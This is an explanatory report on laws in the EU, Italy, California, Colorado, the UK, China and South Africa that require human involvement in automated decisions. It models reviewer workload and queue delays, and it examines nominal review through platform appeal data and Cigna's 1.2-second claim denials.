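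Such slow enforcement did not stop Uber from using automated systems in the meantime, but a fine of this size may still change what other companies do. If a company of similar size thinks it has a 1 in 20 chance of a similar fine, its expected cost is about €41 million, which would pay for some 2.7 million human reviews if each cost €15. A company that made this calculation would hire reviewers, though perhaps only as many as it thought would satisfy a regulator.

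### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the proposal as COM(2025) 837. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the proposed wording and marks changes to the Commission's draft.

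The Commission wanted to remove Article 22's reference to a right but keep the safeguards. A company could then have based a significant decision solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. This would have ended the argument over whether people have to invoke Article 22, since any decision outside the exceptions would clearly have been unlawful.

The change to the contract exception mattered more. It would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A lender that employed analysts could then have used software to make decisions without having to show that the analysts were unable to do the work. In many cases, analysts would have reviewed decisions only on request instead of beforehand, so customers who never asked for a review would no longer have had to wait for an analyst.

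The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. The Council's February 2026 draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi welcomed this. In *The Digital Omnibus*, it calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making.

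But the issue came back within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a 17 April note from the presidency (the government chairing the talks), describes a new version of Article 22. The presidency wrote that it kept "the structure of the prohibition" and the provision's character as a right. The new version moved the Commission's point about contracts to a recital, which explained that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

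A revised draft of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again opened Article 22 with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It also kept the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. But the recital could still lead courts to accept the contract exception more often, so the prohibition could remain in the text but apply to fewer decisions.

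By June the presidency's intentions were less clear. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, lists 17 simplification measures for the GDPR and cookies, none of which concerns Article 22. The presidency may have dropped the amendment, or may have thought it too minor to list. The Council had expected to agree on its position at the end of June. It postponed this after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech industry association.

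The Council agreed its negotiating position, or mandate, on 21 October 2026 and announced it the same day (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two summaries of the mandate, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), mention no change to Article 22. This is weak evidence that the article stays as it is, because a short summary could easily omit a reworded paragraph or a new recital. It remains unconfirmed whether the mandate leaves the article alone, adopts the spring wording or changes only the recital.

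The European Parliament had not adopted its position when the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin published its summary on 24 November 2026. Parliament must do so before negotiations with the Council can begin. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites an assessment by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. These attitudes concern digital rules in general, so they are weak evidence of how Parliament would vote on Article 22. The GDPR's current text applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a new one.

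### A clerk who approves 500 recommendations a day

Suppose a lender's software recommends a decision on every application, and a clerk approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, she has about 58 seconds for each. Are the lender's decisions solely automated?

Whether the reviewer's involvement is meaningful depends on what her review is supposed to catch, and on whether she can see the relevant documents and refuse to follow the software. Her speed alone doesn't settle the question, because a minute may be enough to check that the name on an application matches the name on an identity card, but it is too short to work out whether an unusual income is genuine.

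Her approval of every case is also ambiguous. If the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, about ten of the decisions she reviews each day are mistakes, and a month without an override would show that she isn't catching them. If it is wrong once in 10,000 cases, she would review one mistake every 20 working days on average, so a month without an override would prove very little. A judge would need to know how often the software errs, and usually only the lender can find out.

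If the clerk's review is meaningful, Article 22 doesn't apply to the lender's decisions. Refused customers then have no right under it to have a person reconsider their case, and they have a weaker claim to an explanation. If her review is only nominal, the decisions are solely automated and unlawful unless an exception applies. The lender therefore benefits if the clerk appears to review cases meaningfully, whether or not she does. Its customers may be worse off than those of a lender that openly uses software alone under the contract exception, who can at least demand that a person look at their case.

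The Amsterdam ruling gives customers some protection against this, since the lender would have to explain what the clerk does and what she knows, but only after somebody sues. The SCHUFA ruling might also help if the recommendations come from an outside bureau, because a lender that follows all of them surely draws strongly on them. The same reasoning is less certain to cover software the lender runs itself, because the Court wanted to close a gap between the company that decides and the company that can explain, and here they are the same company.

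The lender could organise her day better by spending most of it on refusals. Suppose 450 of the 500 recommendations are to approve a loan and 50 are to refuse one. If she spends ten seconds on each approval, she finishes them in 75 minutes and has about eight minutes for each refusal. That might be enough for a real review of the decisions customers are most likely to contest.

The 450 approvals would then effectively be automated. Few of those customers would complain, but the GDPR does not exempt favourable decisions, so the lender would still need an exception. It would have to argue that automating the approvals is necessary, even though it employs someone who could make them. The Commission's wording would remove this difficulty, and the recital in the Council's spring drafts would reduce it.

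## Other laws that require a human, and how they are changing

Beyond Article 22, laws require human involvement in three main ways. Some require a person to decide before anything takes effect. Others let software decide but offer a human review on request. A third approach, used in the EU's AI Act, requires the makers of certain systems to design them so that people can supervise them. This takes time before a system goes on sale but need not slow individual decisions afterwards.

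### A person before the decision takes effect

Italy has had one of the strictest of these rules since 23 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179 bars employers that use AI from basing final decisions about hiring, changing or ending someone's employment solely on automated processing. This includes disciplinary measures and performance assessments. A person must make an effective and independent decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule has no exception for employees who consent.

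If an employer breaks the rule, its decision is void. When a dismissal is void, Italian courts normally order the employer to take the worker back and pay lost wages. If a warehouse dismissed 30 people because of their productivity scores and couldn't show that anyone had considered their cases, all 30 might get their jobs back, even if the scores were accurate. Dismissed workers also have more reason to enforce the rule than a regulator with thousands of companies to watch.

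Article 41 leaves out recruitment and candidate selection. If software cuts 2,000 applications to 50, a person must decide whom to hire from the 50, but Article 41 doesn't protect the other 1,950. Article 22 still does, because a national decree can't repeal an EU regulation. Article 22 allows automated rejection if a national law authorises it and protects candidates' rights. An employer might argue that the exclusion in Article 41 is such a law, but it is hard to see how an exclusion protects candidates' rights.

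California took two attempts to pass a similar law. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers or to deactivate their accounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In his message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected mainly to other parts of the bill, which would have made employers notify workers about "even the most innocuous tools" and stopped them from using customer ratings as a system's main input. He also wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

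The bill's sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, returned in 2026 with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September. It applies from 1 July 2027. Employers don't have to notify workers until after they use the software, and they may cite customer reviews to support a decision, so the new law avoids both of Newsom's objections. Legislators also weakened it in other ways before it passed. The table compares the final law with earlier versions, using the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) and the announcement from McNerney's office, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*.

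| | Earlier versions of SB 947 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| The reviewer's task | Independent verification | Corroboration |
| What the worker can obtain | A copy of 12 months of her data | A description of her data |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |
| Worker's own suit for damages | Allowed | Not allowed |

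Deactivation was what the Dutch authority fined Uber for, and the National Law Review notes that the final law specifically leaves out gig workers.

The quality of the review depends most on what the reviewer has to do. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires an employer that relies primarily on a system's output to have a person corroborate the decision. That person may use other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses, but may also use the data that produced the output. Suppose a system flags a packer for two idle hours because her scanner lost its connection. A manager who checks only the scanner's log will find the same two idle hours and corroborate the decision, while one who asks her supervisor will probably learn about the lost connection. Either review could satisfy the law, although checking the log would not reveal the mistake.

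If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the law bars the employer from using it. The law puts the burden of proof on the employer, much as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the sentence that shifts this burden refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a remnant of an earlier draft, so employers may dispute whether it applies to dismissals.

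The penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes $50 of a manager's time, the penalty alone justifies the review only if the employer expects the state to punish more than one violation in ten. This calculation understates the risk, because an employer might also have to pay punitive damages and legal fees. According to the National Law Review, workers can sue for penalties on the state's behalf but not for their own lost wages. A union can waive the law altogether in a collective agreement that provides its own protection against management by algorithm.

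In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, McNerney's office called SB 947 the first law of its kind in the United States. New York and New Jersey are considering similar bills. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, with the limit rising to $40,000 for wilful or repeated violations. The federal bill is unlikely to advance, according to the National Law Review.

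### A person only if somebody asks

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, lets companies make most significant decisions by software alone. A lender, for example, no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract or that the customer consented. It has to tell the customer about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, reports that the regulator describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

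A refused customer has roughly the same rights as she would have had under Article 22's contract exception. But she has lost the chance that the law would make a person consider her application first. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, pointed this out to Parliament in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. Section 80 sets no deadline for the human review, though ministers may set one by regulation.

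Stricter conditions remain for decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. The company needs the person's explicit consent. Otherwise, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must either have a legal basis or be necessary for a contract. The word "partly" could cause lenders trouble. If their software reads bank statements and lowers a score because of payments to a clinic, they may have used health data without intending to.

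Ministers may also decide by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement, if both houses of Parliament approve. They could decide, for example, whether a clerk who has 58 seconds per file is meaningfully involved. This could give British companies a clearer answer than the SCHUFA ruling gave European ones, but the answer would depend on who was in government.

The same section has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. A police force may withhold the usual safeguards where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation. It must then have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, without waiting for a request. This makes sense because a suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't request a review. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity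 to "accept, reject or influence" it. Nominal review would apparently be enough to keep a decision out of that category, even if the officer who could step in never does.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has since asked employers for more human involvement than the act requires. It examined automated recruitment at a selection of employers and found benefits, especially early in hiring, but also inconsistent human involvement and too little monitoring for bias. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the ICO expects employers to review their systems for bias every month and tell candidates they can ask for a human review. In draft guidance, it also urges caution about letting software make final decisions. A careful employer may keep its recruiters because of this guidance, but an employer that offers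 all the safeguards can lawfully let software reject candidates.

Colorado also gives people a review on request. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If software materially influenced a decision that went against someone, the company must describe the software's role to that person within 30 days. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", but the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a condition that could leave the right with little or no effect.

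Under the act's definition of review, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. She must not default to the system's output, and she needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output. The definition doesn't specify how long the review must take. A trained reviewer with full authority and 58 seconds per file might formally meet most of the requirements, though she would struggle to consider much evidence.

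The act doesn't define "commercially reasonable". Paying an analyst for half an hour seems reasonable when a customer has lost a $31,000 car loan, but perhaps not when she has lost an insurance policy that costs $12 a month. It is also unclear whether a company can argue that it has too few reviewers. If it can, the companies that cut the most staff would have the strongest argument. The attorney general must adopt rules on this part of the act by 1 January 2027 and could settle both points.

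Colorado's act protects people better than Article 22 in one respect, because it applies even when a person makes the decision, as long as the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Article 22 stops applying once a clerk meaningfully reviews every case. A lender in Colorado therefore can't escape the act by adding a clerk, and it has less reason to pretend that the clerk's review is meaningful. According to a comparison on Mondaq, Connecticut's new employment law, Public Act 26-15, also covers decisions that a person makes using such software.

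### The federal challenge to Colorado's law

Colorado's act replaces a broader one from 2024 that never took effect. The earlier act imposed a duty of care on companies that used high-risk AI, and required risk assessments and notices to the attorney general. Legislators dropped all of these requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The 2024 act also required an appeal with human review if this was technically feasible, which it nearly always is, since a company can hire a person to read a file. The condition in the new act lets the company consider the cost of the review as well.

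The federal government had meanwhile begun to challenge state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over them, and in April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes the order the court issued on 27 April, on terms the parties had agreed. The court order covers both the old act and its replacement, and bars Colorado's attorney general from investigating or punishing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to suspend the law. The plaintiff can make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

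If Colorado adopted its rules on 1 January 2027, the plaintiff could wait until 29 January to file. If the court ruled on 31 March, companies could not be punished for any violation up to 14 April. The order doesn't strike the act down, so a customer refused a loan in February would still have a right to human review. But only the attorney general can enforce that right, and he could not act on her case even after the order expired.

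Even without the order, enforcement would be lenient at first. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company gets 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. So a company could wait for a complaint before arranging its first review, provided that a late review counts as a cure.

### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the regulations that Newsom wanted to see tested. They cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and health care, and companies that already use automated decision-making technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules define the technology as software that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity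 Audits* notes that decisions with human involvement fall outside the definition. The person involved must understand the output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the decision.

Customers can opt out of the software before it decides about them. An opt-out requires more of the company than a human review does, because the company must have another way to handle the applications of everyone who opts out. But Lowenstein Sandler points out that a company need not offer the opt-out if customers can appeal to a human reviewer.

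An opt-out can require much more human work than an appeal. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender and 100 of them opt out. Analysts must decide those 100 applications from the beginning, and the customers must wait for their answers. If the lender offers an appeal instead, software decides all 1,000 applications. If the software refuses 150 people and 20 of them appeal, analysts review 20 files. Most lenders with good software will probably choose the appeal, which lets them avoid keeping a second lending process. Customers who object to software on principle will then have to be refused before they can reach a person.

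Employers don't have to offer the opt-out, or an appeal in its place, when they use software to hire people or to assign work and pay. Mondaq's comparison links this exception to the thousands of such decisions that some companies make every day. Employers lose the exception if the software doesn't do what they use it for, judges candidates on things unrelated to the job, or discriminates. They must still give notice before using the software, answer requests for information about it and assess its risks.

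### Oversight that the maker must build in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to the company that develops a high-risk system. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, exam marking and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

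Companies that use such a system have a separate duty to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 14 generally doesn't require anyone to examine a case before the decision takes effect. A lender could assign one trained person to watch error rates across 10,000 automated decisions and stop the system if something looked wrong. That person might notice a biased model, but probably not a mistake in one applicant's file.

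The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration and border control if it would be disproportionate.

For most systems, then, Article 14 delays adoption more than it delays individual decisions, because a developer has to design the controls, document them and test whether people can use them. An amending regulation has also postponed the main high-risk duties, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 still applies, so a European lender needs either a person involved in the decision or an exception.

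Some companies may hurry to release systems during the extra 16 months. The act largely exempts systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless somebody later changes their design significantly. A developer with a nearly finished scoring system therefore has a reason to sell it in 2027 and not to improve it much afterwards, even though lenders need to update such software. Large buyers may insist on proper controls anyway, since few banks will want a system they can't correct.

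### Platform workers and patients

Lawmakers have gone furthest towards prior review in two narrower fields. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who work through apps such as Uber's. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer.

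Uber's argument that its suspensions were usually brief would not help it much under this rule, because the directive covers suspensions of any length. A drawback is that if software detects at three in the morning that a driver is cheating passengers, the platform needs someone awake to suspend him. Large platforms can staff a night shift, but a small delivery company may find it cheaper to detect less fraud.

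Member states must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and it is unclear how many will do so on time. Until a country does, platform workers there gain little, because one private party generally can't sue another under an EU directive alone. Uber drivers in that country would have to keep using Article 22.

Since 1 January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Insurers may use software in the process, but its assessment may not be based solely on data about groups of patients. The woman with an uncommon inherited condition would have a right to a decision based on her own circumstances,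 even if nobody had tested the software on patients like her.

The ban covers refusing, delaying and changing care, but not approving it, so an insurer can plausibly let software approve straightforward requests immediately and send only the rest to a doctor. When the law passed, California already required insurers to decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours. An insurer that automates less must therefore employ enough reviewers to meet these deadlines, so SB 1120 may increase its costs more than its decision times.

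### China and South Africa

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her interests, and refuse one made solely by automated means. The article has no list of exceptions like the GDPR's, but a person has to invoke the right to refuse, so software can decide about everyone who doesn't object. The article also doesn't specify what a human reviewer must know or be able to change.

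Section 71 of South Africa's POPIA is closer to the EU's 1995 directive. It bans significant decisions based solely on automated profiling, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions under a law or code of conduct with suitable protections. Legal 500's *Why POPIA's Section 71 Matters For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a company may automate a decision about a contract if it gives the customer what she asked for. If it refuses her, it must let her respond and tell her enough about the software's logic to do so. The section doesn't expressly require a person to read her response. A South African lender can therefore automate approvals freely, whereas a European lender needs an exception.

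### The laws compared

| Law | Type | Scope | Start | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Decree 179, Article 41 | Prior human decision | Final employment decisions, but not candidate selection | 23 October 2026 | Decision is void |
| California, SB 947 | Prior human corroboration | Discipline and dismissal of employees | 1 July 2027 | $500 per violation, possible punitive damages |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Prior human decision, plus review on request | Restriction, suspension and closure of workers' accounts | National law due 2 December 2026 | Fines up to the GDPR's maximum, €20 million or 4% of turnover |
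| California, SB 1120 | Prior human decision | Health insurers' refusals, delays and changes of care | 1 January 2025 | Penalties from state regulators |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | Review on request | Most significant automated decisions, with stricter rules for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 | Fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Review on request, if commercially reasonable | Seven fields, including jobs, credit and health care | 1 January 2027, with enforcement blocked for now | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to cure |
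| California, privacy regulations | Opt-out, or review on request instead | Five fields, including jobs, credit and health care | 1 January 2027 | Penalties under state privacy law |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight built into the system | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China, Article 24 | Right to refuse | Automated decisions with a major effect | 1 November 2021 | Fines up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover in serious cases |
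| South Africa, section 71 | Ban with exceptions, and a right to respond | Significant decisions based on profiling | July 2020, with a year to comply | Regulator's orders, suits for damages |

Since 2025, Italy and California have tightened their rules, and EU governments are due to tighten theirs for platform workers. Britain has loosened its rule, and the EU has postponed Article 14 and is considering changes to Article 22 that could widen that article's contract exception. Colorado's new act requires less than the one it replaced, but the earlier act never applied to anyone, so companies there will have more duties in 2027 than they had in 2025.

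Most of the new requirements for prior review protect people who already have something to lose, such as a job or a driver's account. Applicants get less protection. Italy's rule excludes candidate selection, SB 947 covers only a company's existing employees, and California's privacy regulations make an exception for hiring. A company usually rejects far more applicants than it dismisses employees, so reviewing every rejection in advance would cost it much more. Dismissed employees also know at once what they have lost and often have a union's support, whereas rejected applicants may never learn what they lost.

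## How much delay human review causes, and when it is only nominal

A law that makes a person examine every case and a law that offers a person on request can sound equally protective, but they need very different numbers of reviewers. The work depends on how many decisions a company makes, what share of them people review, and how long each review takes:

$$\text{reviewer hours} = \text{decisions} \times \text{share reviewed} \times \frac{\text{minutes per review}}{60}.$$

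A hypothetical lender's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, 1,500 of them refusals. At this lender, a routine review takes 6 minutes, and a review requested by a customer takes 20 because the reviewer must also read what the customer sent in.

| Who gets a review | Cases a day | Minutes each | Reviewer hours a day | Reviewers working 7 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the decision takes effect | 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 143 |
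| Everyone the software would refuse, before the refusal takes effect | 1,500 | 6 | 150 | 22 |
| The 5 percent of refused customers who ask | 75 | 20 | 25 | 4 |

Review on request stays cheaper than prior review of the refusals until 30 percent of refused customers ask for it.

Whether a company can afford human review depends on how much each decision is worth to it. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a six-minute review costs $4. Einav and colleagues attributed about $1,000 of extra profit per car loan to automated scoring, so a lender could pay someone to review each decision before it takes effect and still gain from its software. A platform earns almost nothing from removing a rude comment, so it could not afford $4 for each review.

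### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

The number of reviewer hours doesn't show how long customers wait. Suppose the lender has to review all 1,500 daily refusals in advance but employs 20 reviewers instead of 22. They finish 1,400 files a day, so the backlog grows by 100 a day. After 250 working days, 25,000 files are waiting, and a new file waits about 18 working days for a reviewer. The backlog keeps growing as long as files come in faster than reviewers finish them.

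Hiring the two missing reviewers stops the backlog from growing, but it shrinks only slowly. The team can now finish 1,540 files a day, 40 more than arrive, so clearing the 25,000 waiting files would take 625 working days.

Customers wait even when there are enough reviewers, because applications don't arrive evenly. In the standard textbook model of one reviewer, with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait before a review begins is

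$$\frac{u}{1-u} \times \text{average review time},$$

where $u$ is the share of her time that the reviewer is busy. With six-minute reviews, a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time keeps customers waiting 24 minutes on average. At 95 percent they wait almost two hours, and at 99 percent almost ten. A large team sharing one queue does much better than this, but its waits also climb steeply as the spare time runs out. That spare time looks like waste to a manager who watches only costs.

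A manager with a growing queue can hire people, automate more of the work if the law allows it, or let customers give up. She can also shorten the reviews, which costs nothing and cuts the delay at once, but can make them nominal without anyone intending it. Ten reviewers can keep up with 1,500 refusals a day if each review takes 2.8 minutes instead of 6, and five can keep up if each review takes 1.4 minutes.

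### Complaints to online platforms

Online platforms review decisions on request at a very large scale. The EU's Digital Services Act lets them remove posts automatically, but Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6) bars the platform from deciding these complaints solely by automated means and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions.

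According to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026), TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software removed 94.1 percent of them without human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, about 41 percent fewer than in October 2024. TikTok has to involve people in handling complaints, but that duty evidently did not stop it from automating the original decisions.

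Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the latest figures on complaints from the platforms' own reports. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed themselves, fully or partly, in 39.1 percent. For the law's first two years, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower reversal rate, 30 percent of 165 million contested decisions. Reversal rates vary widely between platforms.

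| Platform | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

Over the same six months, TikTok removed about 112 million items, so users contested at most about 14 percent of removals. The true share is probably lower, because people also complain about suspended accounts, hidden posts and rejected reports of illegal content.

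TikTok describes its software as far more accurate than the reversals suggest. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the company said that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions in that half-year later proved accurate. That leaves about 2.5 million mistakes, yet TikTok reversed some 7.1 million decisions after complaints, so the two figures must measure partly different things. Even so, they suggest that mistakes are much more common among the decisions users complain about than among automated decisions in general.

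A rough calculation shows why a platform would resist reviewing every removal in advance. If each review took two minutes and each moderator worked 900 hours in half a year, both invented figures, handling TikTok's 15.4 million complaints would take about 514,000 hours, or about 16 percent of its moderators' time. Reviewing all 112 million removals before they took effect would take 3.7 million hours, more than all its moderators would work in that period.

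It is less clear what the people who handle complaints do. TikTok's reversal rate shows that its complaint process doesn't always confirm the original decision, but software can reverse a decision too. Article 20(6) might require a person to read every complaint, or it might allow software to sort the complaints and trained staff to approve the results in batches. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that its users complain without cause, or that its reviewers rarely disagree with the software.

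A reviewer also needs the user's explanation. In October 2025 the Commission found provisionally that Meta's appeal process makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If the Commission is right, Meta's reviewers have little more information than the software had. Meta denies breaking the law.

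Platforms can also shorten the queue by refusing to process some users' complaints. The act requires them to suspend processing for users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, nearly all by YouTube. Some of this is surely necessary, since one person with a script can occupy many reviewers. But platforms decide which complaints are unfounded, and they save money whenever they decide that one is.

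Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body, but they submitted only 14,989 disputes, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Maynard found that 85.5 percent of decided disputes went against the platform. Some platforms lose by not taking part, so this figure isn't an error rate. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) describes many default decisions, in which the user wins because the platform doesn't hand over the disputed content.

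### What makes a review meaningful

Human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Regulators differ in how they word this and which parts they emphasise.

Under the Working Party's 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, as well as having authority and competence. When a customer requests a review, the guidelines call for a "thorough assessment" that includes anything the customer has added, in a passage the ICO quotes. Commenting on the Uber fine, the National Law Review concluded that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough.

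The British regulator, the ICO, goes into more detail in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says that a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still influence the outcome, and should have discretion to change it. She should also understand how the system works and where it fails, and take account of the data behind the decision. She has to do this for every person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions remain solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as review either, since that happens long before anyone applies.

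The ICO published this guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned a final version for the summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

California's privacy regulations come close to the British test. They require the reviewer to understand and analyse the output, according to the National Law Review, but they don't specify what the reviewer should know about the system's limits.

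None of the three sets a minimum time. Time is the easiest condition for an employer to fail while appearing to comply, because it can write authority, training and access to the file into a job description, but the time reviewers have depends on how many people it hires.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO found this pattern among employers that use software to score job candidates. Most of them believed that the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that it was in effect making the decisions about many candidates. One case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to look at all the scores and can open every candidate's answers, but she studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely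 automated.

The manager has the authority to advance a candidate marked red and can see the candidates' answers, but she has too many applications to review them all. Only her successful candidates have had a human decision, so the people with most reason to want a review are the least likely to get one. Asking the employer for the average time its managers spend per candidate would not reveal this, because three minutes could mean ten for some candidates and a few seconds for the rest.

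The employer can fix the problem by properly reviewing the red candidates or by admitting that software rejects them and offering the legal safeguards. The second option is much cheaper, and British law now allows it for most decisions. Companies therefore have less reason to use nominal review, which benefits them most where automation is unlawful or carries duties they would like to avoid.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

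The best-known case of apparently nominal review concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PXDX system, which compared the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match on Cigna's list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor signed a denial stating that the care was medically unnecessary. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

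Cigna's doctors issued more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each denial. At 1.2 seconds per case, a reviewer could get through the invented lender's 10,000 cases in 3.3 hours.

Cigna rejected this account. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said patients had already received the care, so the denials affected only who paid. The company declined to explain the spreadsheet behind the figures, but former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the numbers in it were denials.

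If the report is accurate, the doctors were competent and had the authority to pay any claim, but they lacked time and information. Cigna could therefore have passed a test that covered only competence and authority. It also sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled, which gave them little reason to slow down.

The pace mattered because a conventional denial, which goes through a nurse and a doctor, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. For small bills, it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It was then paying for every such test without looking at the file. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A real review of each one would probably have cost more than that. Requiring real review can thus make denials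 more expensive, and for small claims the added expense may be enough that the company pays instead.

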